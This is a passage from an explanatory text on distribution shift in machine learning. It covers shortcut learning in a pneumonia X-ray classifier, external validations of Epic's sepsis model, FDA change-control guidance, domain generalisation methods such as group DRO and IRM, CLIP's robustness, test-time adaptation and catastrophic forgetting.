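In most of the experiments so far, researchers introduced the shift or noise themselves, so they knew what had changed. When a hospital adopts a model developed elsewhere, its patients, equipment and even definition of the disease may differ from those behind the training data. Distribution shift is then only one of several possible causes of a disappointing result.

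### A pneumonia classifier in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a standard image network on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, then tested it on other X-rays from all three sources. The screening task was simulated, so the errors harmed nobody.

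The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
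| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 when the test mixed their patients, but only 0.733 and 0.805 when each hospital was tested separately. The mixed test was easier because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were labeled "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% of NIH's. About 92% of the pneumonia cases in the mixed test therefore came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other X-rays came from NIH. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would correctly order about 73% of pairs of one pneumonia X-ray and one other, tie on 25% and get 2% wrong. With ties counted as half, its AUC would be about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried such a rule and measured 0.861.

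A network can use this shortcut only if the image reveals the hospital. Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify the source of each X-ray, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. Cropping out the token would not have hidden the source, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

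They then tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals caused the network to rely on the hospital. They built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on the mixed test and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the mixed test and 0.641 in Indiana. Relying on the hospital clearly raised the score on the mixed test. It probably also lowered the score in Indiana, but only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.641 score runs from 0.552 to 0.730.

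In the main result, the network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the developer's own test and 0.815 in Indiana, which was still the highest score any of the three networks achieved there. Pooling the data had made the developer's test score a large overestimate of performance in Indiana, but it had not made the network worse for patients there.

The sites also defined a positive case differently. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sites used. Most of Mount Sinai's patients were also too unstable to leave their beds for an ordinary X-ray, while all of Indiana's were outpatients. Zech and colleagues could not determine how much each difference contributed.

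The same risk exists within a single hospital. A network could distinguish Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% compared with 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

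Zech and colleagues also describe a shortcut that tests at other hospitals might not expose. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so many X-rays labeled "collapsed lung" show the tube. A network that detected tubes could do well on stored X-rays from any hospital, but it would miss untreated patients in an emergency department.

### The Epic sepsis model

Traces of treatment also complicated the best-known failure of a deployed medical model. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells health-record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before outside researchers had published a test of it.

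Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) carried out that test in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They examined 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019, using an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range. Their published totals give this breakdown:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
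| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations. Only 12% of those alerts were correct, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Clinicians had also given timely antibiotics to most of the patients with sepsis whom the model identified. It found 183 who had not received them in time, one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert. The study did not measure harm to patients.

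The Epic sepsis model's AUC was 0.63 in the University of Michigan team's evaluation, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US public health authorities and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Because the model also used antibiotics as an input, it could do well at predicting cases that a doctor had already recognised, just as a network could detect collapsed lungs from the chest tubes used to treat them.

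The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures is poor evidence of distribution shift because the two tests measured different things. The model might have scored badly by Michigan's definition even at the hospitals that supplied its training data.

There is better evidence that the model's accuracy depended on which hospital used it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across published tests. Some of that range may come from differences in method. But the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that a single team also found differences among nine hospitals, using data from more than 800,000 patient encounters.

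Epic disputed the 2021 findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning needed before real use. It added that the model would probably have caught the 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would then have missed more than the 67% of cases it already missed. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the low AUC, because AUC measures how well the model ranks patients across all thresholds.

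### The revised model in four health systems

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It replaced the original formula with a large set of decision trees, adopted the international Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis, and let each hospital train the model on its own past patients. These changes addressed the disputed labels and the differences between hospitals.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 encounters at four US health systems as they began to use the model, which each system had first trained on its own records. The researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model would catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

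| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed to catch 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerted patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

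This time the results were consistent with the AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic, the vendor, had reported. The new version did better than the old one at every site. The old version, which ran silently on the same patients, had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84.

Performance varied between sites even after local training. A hospital in Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases, so it would catch fewer if it copied Emory's threshold of 37. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is easier to predict when it begins before a patient enters hospital, and the two sites with the highest AUCs also had the most cases that began in the emergency department. Another possible explanation is that Michigan and Oregon are specialist centres with more complicated patients. The study was not designed to separate these explanations, but each involves differences between the patients at the four sites.

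The last row of the table qualifies the 60% figure. The researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before a blood count was available, because the model cannot give reliable scores in the first hour without one. At Michigan, those patients made up 30% of sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the rest would mean catching about 42% of all cases.

False alarms remained common too. Staff had to evaluate between 21 and 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next 12 hours. In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the revised version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

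### When predictions change the data

A sepsis alert can change both what happens to a patient and what the records show. In 2026, Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if the patient had organ dysfunction and a clinician had ordered a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert makes a clinician more likely to order the culture and antibiotics, so it can also make the patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis.

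This can mislead a developer in either direction. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will develop sepsis if nobody intervenes, and the model flags 150 patients, including 60 of the 100. In one hospital, clinicians treat the flagged patients early and prevent sepsis in half of the 60. In another, treatment comes too late to prevent any cases, but the alerts affect who gets the diagnosis. Ten flagged patients with organ damage from another cause receive cultures and antibiotics, so they count as sepsis cases, while ten unflagged patients with sepsis do not receive them, so they do not count.

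| | Without any response to alerts | Early treatment prevents sepsis | Alerts affect the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, sepsis recorded | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Not flagged, sepsis recorded | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| Recorded cases that the model flagged | 60% | 43% | 70% |
| Flagged patients with recorded sepsis | 40% | 20% | 47% |

The model is identical in all three columns. In the first hospital, it helps patients, which makes its performance appear to have worsened, and a drift detector that monitors errors could raise an alarm. In the second, its performance appears to have improved even though it has not prevented anything.

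Retraining on these records can make matters worse. In the hospital with early treatment, the flagged patients seem to have a 20% risk of sepsis instead of 40%. If the retrained model raises alerts only above 30%, it will stop flagging them. Clinicians will then stop treating them early, and their risk will return to 40%. In the other hospital, the retrained model will learn to mistake certain kinds of organ damage for sepsis and to miss the kinds of patients clinicians overlooked. These label errors are systematic, so collecting more records would reinforce them.

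Wong and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have affected their labels and made the model look more accurate than it was. They give two reasons to think the effect was small. Sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new version arrived, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one, so clinicians had less reason to change their habits. Neither reason is conclusive. The number of recorded cases can stay the same even when alerts affect diagnosis. In the example, it is 100 with or without that effect, although the errors differ. Comparing the two versions also cannot reveal an effect that they share.

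The researchers would have preferred to run both versions without showing clinicians the scores, but could not because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. Models are therefore easiest to evaluate before people depend on them.

### What the FDA asks of developers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices, including software, before sale. A model that needs regular retraining could therefore require a new application for each change. Under the FDA's current policy, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a developer can submit a plan for future changes with the original application. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the changes it covers need no further application. The recommendations are not legally binding.

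The plan describes the intended modifications and the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and assesses their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The developer of a pneumonia classifier, for example, might plan to retrain it whenever a hospital replaced its scanners. The plan could require a test on recent X-rays from that hospital, set a minimum accuracy, and explain how the developer would check that performance had not fallen elsewhere. Changes outside the plan can still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

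Such a plan covers changes that a developer makes to the model. A separate FDA document on managing AI devices throughout their use, published as a draft in January 2025, covers monitoring for changes in the world. It encourages developers to monitor performance after release for problems such as drift, according to *AI as health care*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The document was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA listed finishing it among its top priorities for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

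Devices built on generative AI raise a further problem because another company may supply and update the underlying model. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate and monitor these devices. Its discussion paper, which sets no requirements, raises the possibility that manufacturers may need to monitor the underlying model as well as their own (National Law Review, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards (Mondaq, *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, 2026). This would work only if the monitoring could separate a device's accuracy from its effects on treatment and diagnosis, which the sepsis researchers could not fully do even with records from four health systems.

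## Training for unseen conditions, 2019 to 2026

Monitoring can find a failure only once a model is in use, so researchers have also tried to train models that stay accurate in conditions absent from their training data. In this task, called domain generalisation, the developer typically has labelled data from several sources, such as different hospitals or cameras, but no data from the place where the model will be used. It is harder than domain adaptation, which provides at least unlabelled inputs from that place. The impossibility theorems of 2010 therefore apply here too, and every method has to assume that something stays fixed between the training sources and the new one.

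### The worst group

Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the lowest average error, so a small group has little influence on the result. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) looks for the model f that minimises

max over groups g of R_g(f),

where R_g(f) is the average loss on group g. The loss on any mixture of the groups is an average of their separate losses, so it can't exceed the loss on the worst group. A model that does well on the worst group is therefore protected against any change in the groups' proportions.

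The blood marker indicates disease above 10 in young patients and above 20 in old ones. Suppose that readings between 10 and 20 are evenly spread. Standard training on a mostly young population gives a threshold of 10, which misclassifies 20% of old patients. Group DRO gives a threshold of 15, which misclassifies 10% of each group, so its error is 10% whatever the mix of ages. In the mostly old population, this is better than the 14% error of standard training but worse than the 6% that a developer who knew the new mix could get by reweighting. Group DRO has no guarantee for a third group of patients that appears after training.

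Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested the method on three tasks, each with a known shortcut. In Waterbirds, only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a water bird on land. In CelebA, 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show a blond man. In MultiNLI, a network has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a shortcut to the answer "contradicts". The table gives accuracy on the worst group of test examples.

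| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, usual settings | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, usual settings | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Standard training, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

With the usual settings, group DRO helped on only one task. A large network can fit every training example, so its training loss gets close to zero on every group, leaving the worst-group objective little to improve. Early stopping prevents this. It made standard training much worse on the rare groups in two of the tasks, because a network learns the shortcut first and the exceptions last, but it let group DRO raise accuracy on those groups. A much stronger penalty on large weights had a similar effect on the two image tasks. The average accuracy of early-stopped group DRO was 1 to 4 points lower than that of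 standard training at its usual settings.

The method needs a group label for every training example, so somebody has to know the shortcut in advance. A developer who knows it has simpler options. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) balanced the classes or groups by either discarding examples from the large ones or giving more weight to the small ones. This matched the specialised methods, trained faster and added no settings to tune. On Waterbirds, cutting all four groups to the size of the smallest would leave just 224 images. Idrissi and colleagues also found that group labels matter most when choosing between finished models, and much less during training. This fits later tests by Qiao and Low, in which standard training with access to group labels did about as well on clean Waterbirds and CelebA data as group DRO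 did in the table.

### One predictor for every environment

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) has the more ambitious aim of discovering the shortcut from the data. *Invariant Risk Minimization* explains the idea with photographs of cows and camels. If 80% of the cows in one country stand on green pasture, and 90% in another, the link between cows and green is strong in both, but its strength varies, which suggests that it may fail elsewhere. Pooling and shuffling the photographs would hide this variation.

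IRM therefore keeps the training environments separate. It looks for features of the input that let a single classifier be the best one in every environment. From the combinations of features and classifier that meet this condition, it selects the one with the lowest total error.

A regression example in the paper shows what this rules out. To make it concrete, let X₁ be the rainfall upstream, Y the height of a river, and X₂ the reading of a gauge on a bridge:

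Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1.

The best prediction of Y from both inputs gives rainfall a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and the gauge σ²/(σ² + 1). The gauge's weight is therefore 0.91 in an environment where σ² is 10 and 0.95 in one where it is 20. A predictor that uses only rainfall gives it a weight of 1 in both. IRM would select the rainfall-only predictor, although it is less accurate on all the training data. This helps if the gauge breaks, since a predictor that relies on a stuck gauge can be wrong by any amount.

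Group DRO would not lead to this choice. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, minimising the worst environment's error is equivalent to minimising some weighted average of the environments' errors, and every such average favours the gauge.

Finding the exact IRM solution is too hard for a neural network, so the paper proposes a substitute called IRMv1. Its training objective is

Σ over environments e of [R_e(f) + λ · (slope of R_e(w·f) at w = 1)²].

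The second term measures whether multiplying all the model's outputs by a number w slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss in that environment. If it would, the model is not optimal there, and the term adds a penalty whose size depends on λ.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that this test is too weak in a simplified version of Coloured MNIST with two inputs, shape and colour. Shape agrees with the label 90% of the time in every environment. Colour agrees 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

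| Squared loss | Colour agrees 80% | Colour agrees 75% | Colour agrees 10% (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with the scaling test | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Exact IRM ignores colour, and its loss stays the same. The version with the scaling test relies on colour even more than standard training does. Its predictions are slightly too confident when shape and colour agree and not confident enough when they disagree. These errors cancel in both training environments, so no single multiplier improves the loss, and the model passes the test. All three predictors still choose the class by shape, so relying on colour harms their confidence here but not their accuracy.

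Exact IRM can also fail. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analysed data in which some features keep the same relation to the label in every environment and others do not. In the linear case, IRM finds the right predictor only if there are more training environments than changing features. If X-rays differ between hospitals in brightness, patient position and scanner marks, the developer needs data from at least four hospitals, and real images probably have far more than three such features. In the non-linear case, a model can come close to satisfying the IRM objective by using the right features near the training environments and behaving like a model from standard training everywhere else. Such a model can be wrong about almost every example when the changing features' relation to the label is reversed in the test environment.

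### Nine methods under equal conditions

By 2020, dozens of papers had reported new methods that beat standard training on unseen domains. They used different networks, data sets and ways of tuning, so nobody could tell whether the methods or the tuning had produced the gains. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test called DomainBed, with seven collections of images, each divided into domains. Two consist of altered handwritten digits. The others include photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and pictures from wildlife cameras in different places.

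The researchers held out one domain at a time and trained on the rest. They tested nine methods, each with the same network design and 20 random choices of hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that training does not adjust. They then repeated the study twice with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in all. The table shows average accuracy on the unseen domains for six of the methods. The columns differ in the data used to choose among the 20 trained models.

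| | Held-out images from the training domains | A training domain left out in turn | Images from the target domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training (ERM) | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| Domain-adversarial network | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| CORAL (matches feature averages and correlations) | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| Mixup | 67.1% | 63.6% | 69.0% |

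No method beat standard training by more than a point in any column. Standard training also beat the best published results on four of the collections, by between 0.8 and 2 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation (training on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of the images). Much of the earlier progress may therefore have come from comparing new methods with a weak baseline, though the same improvements could in principle help the other methods too.

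Most of the average shortfall of IRM and group DRO comes from one collection, DomainNet, where standard training scored 41.2%, IRM 35.7% and group DRO 33.7%. Group DRO's guarantee covers new mixtures of known groups, but every test domain in DomainBed was new, so DomainBed does not test what group DRO was designed for.

Later comparisons reached similar conclusions. Qiao and Low cite six studies from 2021 to 2023 in which standard training, or a simple variant of it, was competitive with specialised methods. Their own 2024 tests found no clear evidence that the specialised methods work better on real images. They also cite work suggesting that standard training may already learn good enough features, in which case the remaining problem is how the network's last layer weighs them. The robust training methods that Oh and colleagues tried on infrared tissue images in 2026 did not help either.

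### Choosing a model without target data

The last column of the table is only for comparison, because the target domain is no longer unseen once a developer has labelled images from it. But the column shows that training can produce a good model that the developer then discards.

Coloured MNIST is the clearest case. When the unseen domain is the one with reversed colours, a model that uses only colour scores higher on the images available for model selection than one that recognises the digits. Any sensible developer would therefore choose the colour model, which then fails on the unseen domain. IRM models chosen this way averaged 51.8% accuracy over the three domains, and standard models averaged 52.0%. The averages rose to 70.2% and 58.5% when models were chosen using target images, so IRM had produced better models, but developers needed target labels to identify them.

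Each way of choosing a method's settings relies on an assumption about the new domain. Testing on held-out images from the training domains assumes the new domain resembles them. Leaving out one training domain at a time assumes the new domain differs from the training domains about as much as they differ from each other, and leaves fewer domains for training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. Many published methods had no such rule, and some researchers may have tuned on the test domain without reporting it.

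### Shifts from real applications

Testing whether a model trained on photographs can recognise cartoons is convenient but unrealistic, because anyone who needed it to do so could collect cartoons for training. For *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) worked with specialists in several fields to assemble ten data sets with shifts that occur in practice. The tasks include recognising animals in pictures from new wildlife cameras, detecting tumours in tissue from a new hospital, and predicting the biological activity of molecules with unfamiliar structures. Others involve product reviews by new customers and code from new software projects.

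Some of the tasks also measure a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. In one, the model classifies how the land in a satellite image is used. The test images are from later years than the training images but from the same regions. One model correctly classified 55.3% of test images from the Americas but only 32.8% of those from Africa. It is unclear how much of this gap is due to scarce training data, because African sites may also be harder to classify.

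Standard training did substantially worse out of distribution on all ten WILDS data sets, and existing robust methods did not close the gap. However, Koh and colleagues accepted only data sets where accuracy fell. They list several realistic shifts that they left out because accuracy hardly fell, including recognising objects from cars in different places and judging product reviews from different years. WILDS is therefore good evidence that serious failures occur outside the laboratory, but it can't be used to estimate how common they are.

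### The accuracy line

For many distribution shifts, a model's accuracy on data from its training distribution is a good predictor of its accuracy on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each model's out-of-distribution accuracy against its in-distribution accuracy. They rescaled both axes with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which spreads out accuracies near 0% and 100%. On most of the shifts, the models fell close to a straight line.

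For the rebuilt ImageNet test set of Recht and colleagues, the line explained 99.6% of the variation among 219 models. For satellite images from later years, it explained 98.4%. Using more training data from the same distribution, training for longer or changing the hyperparameters moved a model along the line but not off it. The fit was looser for wildlife camera images, where the line explained 88% of the variation among models already trained on ImageNet and only 54% among those trained from scratch.

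Miller and colleagues explain the pattern with two classes of points, each forming a round cloud in many dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α and the spread of the clouds by γ, and also moves the centres in a random direction. A linear classifier's accuracy depends on how far the centres lie from its boundary, measured in units of the spread, so

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy).

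With α/γ = 0.7, an accuracy of 80% on the old distribution falls to about 72% on the new one, 95% falls to about 88%, and 99% falls to about 95%. The random movement hardly matters, because in many dimensions it rarely points against the model's weights. When a shift points against them, the linear relation can fail, as it did in the experiments where label noise reversed it.

The accuracy line also fails on some real data. Tumour-detection networks that were 95% accurate on tissue from their training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on tissue from a new hospital. Averaging each network's results over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Strong data augmentation reduced it, but pretraining on ImageNet did not make accuracy at the training hospitals a better predictor of accuracy at the new one.

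Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 photographs also weakened the relation, to an R² of 0.44. When the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the photographs, R² was 0.93. This supports the theory of round clouds, which predicts a linear relation when the shift stretches the data equally in all directions but not when it changes the data's shape.

The line gives researchers a fairer way to measure robustness. Two models can differ on new data simply because one is better at the task. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) therefore defined effective robustness as

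new accuracy − β(old accuracy),

where β(old accuracy) is the new accuracy that the line predicts. This is a model's height above the line. A high value isn't enough by itself, since a model that scores 50% on both tests may lie well above the line and still be worse than one that falls from 75% to 63%. The paper adds a second measure, relative robustness, which is the change that a training method makes to the new accuracy itself. Few of its 204 models had positive values of both, and none had large values of both.

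### CLIP and its training images

The first models far above the line came in 2021. CLIP was trained on 400 million images and the text that accompanied them on the web. It has an image network and a text network, trained so that the output for each image is closer to the output for its own caption than to the outputs for other captions. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a short description of each class and picks the closest. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on the rebuilt test set, but CLIP lost only about 6.

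CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes:

- the number of training images
- the kinds of images
- the use of captions in training
- the use of descriptions in classifying
- the training objective that matches images to captions.

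Earlier work had ruled out the number of training images as the explanation for robustness, because training on a random subset of a collection lowers accuracy without moving a model off the line that relates accuracy on the original distribution to accuracy under shift.

To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network on these texts in the manner of CLIP and another on the usual class labels for the same photographs. The models trained on captions were roughly as robust as ordinary ImageNet models of the same accuracy. The researchers then searched the captions of about 15 million other Flickr images for the names of ImageNet classes, and used the matches as labels to train an ordinary classifier without the text. It was about as accurate as a model trained like CLIP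 on the same collection. Large gains in effective robustness appeared only when the training images changed. Captions had helped indirectly, by making it possible to train on a huge variety of images that nobody had sorted into classes.

One weakness is that the best model trained on the recovered captions classified only 31.5% of ImageNet images correctly. The conclusion depends on captions making no more difference to a much better model.

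### Solving a shift or including it

Varied training images could help in two ways. They might teach a network to ignore background, angle and style, so that it copes with conditions that none of its training images show. Or they might include the test conditions. ImageNet consists mainly of photographs, and the model with 31.5% accuracy recognised only 2.7% of the objects in a test set of black-and-white sketches. The web is full of sketches, so a model trained on web images has probably seen many, and the sketch test is hardly out of distribution for it. The experiments on CLIP do not separate the two explanations, because changing the source of the training images changes both their variety and their overlap with the tests.

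Miller and colleagues' results suggest that the content of the earlier training data matters more than its volume. Training on ImageNet before the task raised accuracy on both old and new data. It also changed the relation between the two accuracies for wildlife cameras, but for satellite images the models stayed on the same line relating them. The researchers tentatively suggest that ImageNet helps with a new wildlife camera because it shows objects from many angles, whereas satellite images are all taken from directly above. On one rebuilt version of CIFAR-10, CLIP was only slightly above the line, and lower than ImageNet models used without further training.

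Fine-tuning can also undo some of the benefit. Fang and colleagues cite a study in which effective robustness fell almost steadily as a pretrained model was fine-tuned on a particular task, even though fine-tuning usually improves accuracy on that task. A large pretrained model may therefore be a better starting point than an untrained network for a hospital with an unusual scanner, but its scores on public tests are weak evidence of how well it will handle that scanner's images unless its training data included similar ones. As training datasets grow, it also becomes harder to find a test that is new to the model.

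### Adapting during use

Another approach, test-time adaptation, adjusts the model to the inputs it receives. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz thought this was promising. It needs neither target labels nor the original training data, and it usually changes only a small part of the network.

The simplest form corrects the scale of the internal features. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a new camera adds 3 to both. In a batch with equal numbers of each, the average is 3, and subtracting it restores the original values. But in a batch of only cats, the average is 4, and subtracting it leaves every cat at 0, on the boundary between the classes. The subtraction removes the effect of the class frequencies along with the effect of the camera. The same error occurs in domain adaptation when a method matches features across domains with different class frequencies.

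Another form of test-time adaptation also updates some of the weights to make the model more confident, on the theory that confident predictions tend to be right. If the model gives an image a 70% chance of being a cat, the update raises that figure. This helps when most predictions are already correct, but otherwise it reinforces the errors, and each new batch starts from a slightly worse model. The model can eventually call every image a cat with complete certainty, which fully satisfies the objective. Small batches, long runs of one class and many uninterrupted updates make this collapse more likely. Like every method that receives only inputs, test-time adaptation cannot follow a pure concept shift.

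Developers can reduce the risk by skipping the inputs for which the model's predictions are least certain, or by restoring the original weights at regular intervals. But restoring the weights also erases anything the model correctly learned about the new conditions.

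## Neural networks that keep learning, 1989 to 2026

STAGGER updated its counts after every example. A neural network could do much the same by taking a gradient step on each new example, but developers almost always stop training a network before they release it. According to *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), training on new data after release usually gives that data either too much influence or too little. Developers with a lot of new data therefore tend to discard the old network and train another from scratch on all the data, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model.

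Continued training causes two separate problems. A network can quickly lose its earlier skills, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Over a much longer time, it can also become worse at learning anything new, which is called loss of plasticity.

### Forgetting how to add one

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that include a 1, such as 4 + 1. Once it answered all of them correctly, they trained it on the 17 sums that include a 2. French (1999) reports in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* that within five rounds of the new training, the share of old sums the network got right fell from 100% to 20%. After five more rounds it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round it was zero.

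Only the mix of inputs had changed, so this was covariate shift; 4 + 1 was still 5. The network lost rules that were still correct because its training no longer included them. STAGGER and FLORA had faced a different problem, which was to drop rules that had stopped working. People forget more gradually than this network did. In a 1959 experiment, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (such as "dax" with "regal") and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the first pairs faded slowly.

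French traces the problem to the network's single set of shared weights, which is also what lets it generalise. Two weights are enough to show how this works. Suppose a model estimates the cost of a basket of fruit as

w₁ × apples + w₂ × pears,

and that an apple really costs $1 and a pear $2. The model first trains on baskets with a single apple. It reaches w₁ = 1, while w₂ stays at its starting value of 0. It then trains on baskets with one apple and one pear, which cost $3. Its estimate of $1 is $2 too low, and because both fruits are in the basket, gradient descent raises both weights by the same amount. Training ends at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. The estimate for the new basket is now right, but the estimate for a single apple has gone from $1 to $2. Weights of 1 and 2 would have been right for both baskets, but nothing in the second set of examples shows that the apple's price was already correct.

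Researchers early on tried to reduce forgetting by making different examples use different parts of the network. French's method strengthened the few most active hidden units and weakened the rest. This reduced forgetting if there were not too many patterns to learn, but French notes that such sparse coding made networks generalise less well. Other researchers found that interference disappeared in very regular domains if the network had first trained on a random sample from the domain. Networks could also sometimes relearn "forgotten" material very quickly, so the old knowledge was not always gone.

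### Replay and elastic weight consolidation

The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. If single apples stay in the fruit model's training data, their errors push w₁ back down, and training ends at the correct prices. But the store of examples grows with the number of tasks. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) also points out that privacy rules may forbid keeping the data. A developer can instead train a second network to generate imitations of the old examples. Either way, replay assumes that the old labels are still right. If apples go up to $2, the stored baskets will pull the estimate back toward $1, just as outdated examples in a window would.

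Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) stores no old examples. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, add a penalty for changing the weights that mattered most in the old task. After learning task A, the network learns task B by minimising

L_B(θ) + Σ over weights i of (λ/2) · F_i · (θ_i − θ*_A,i)².

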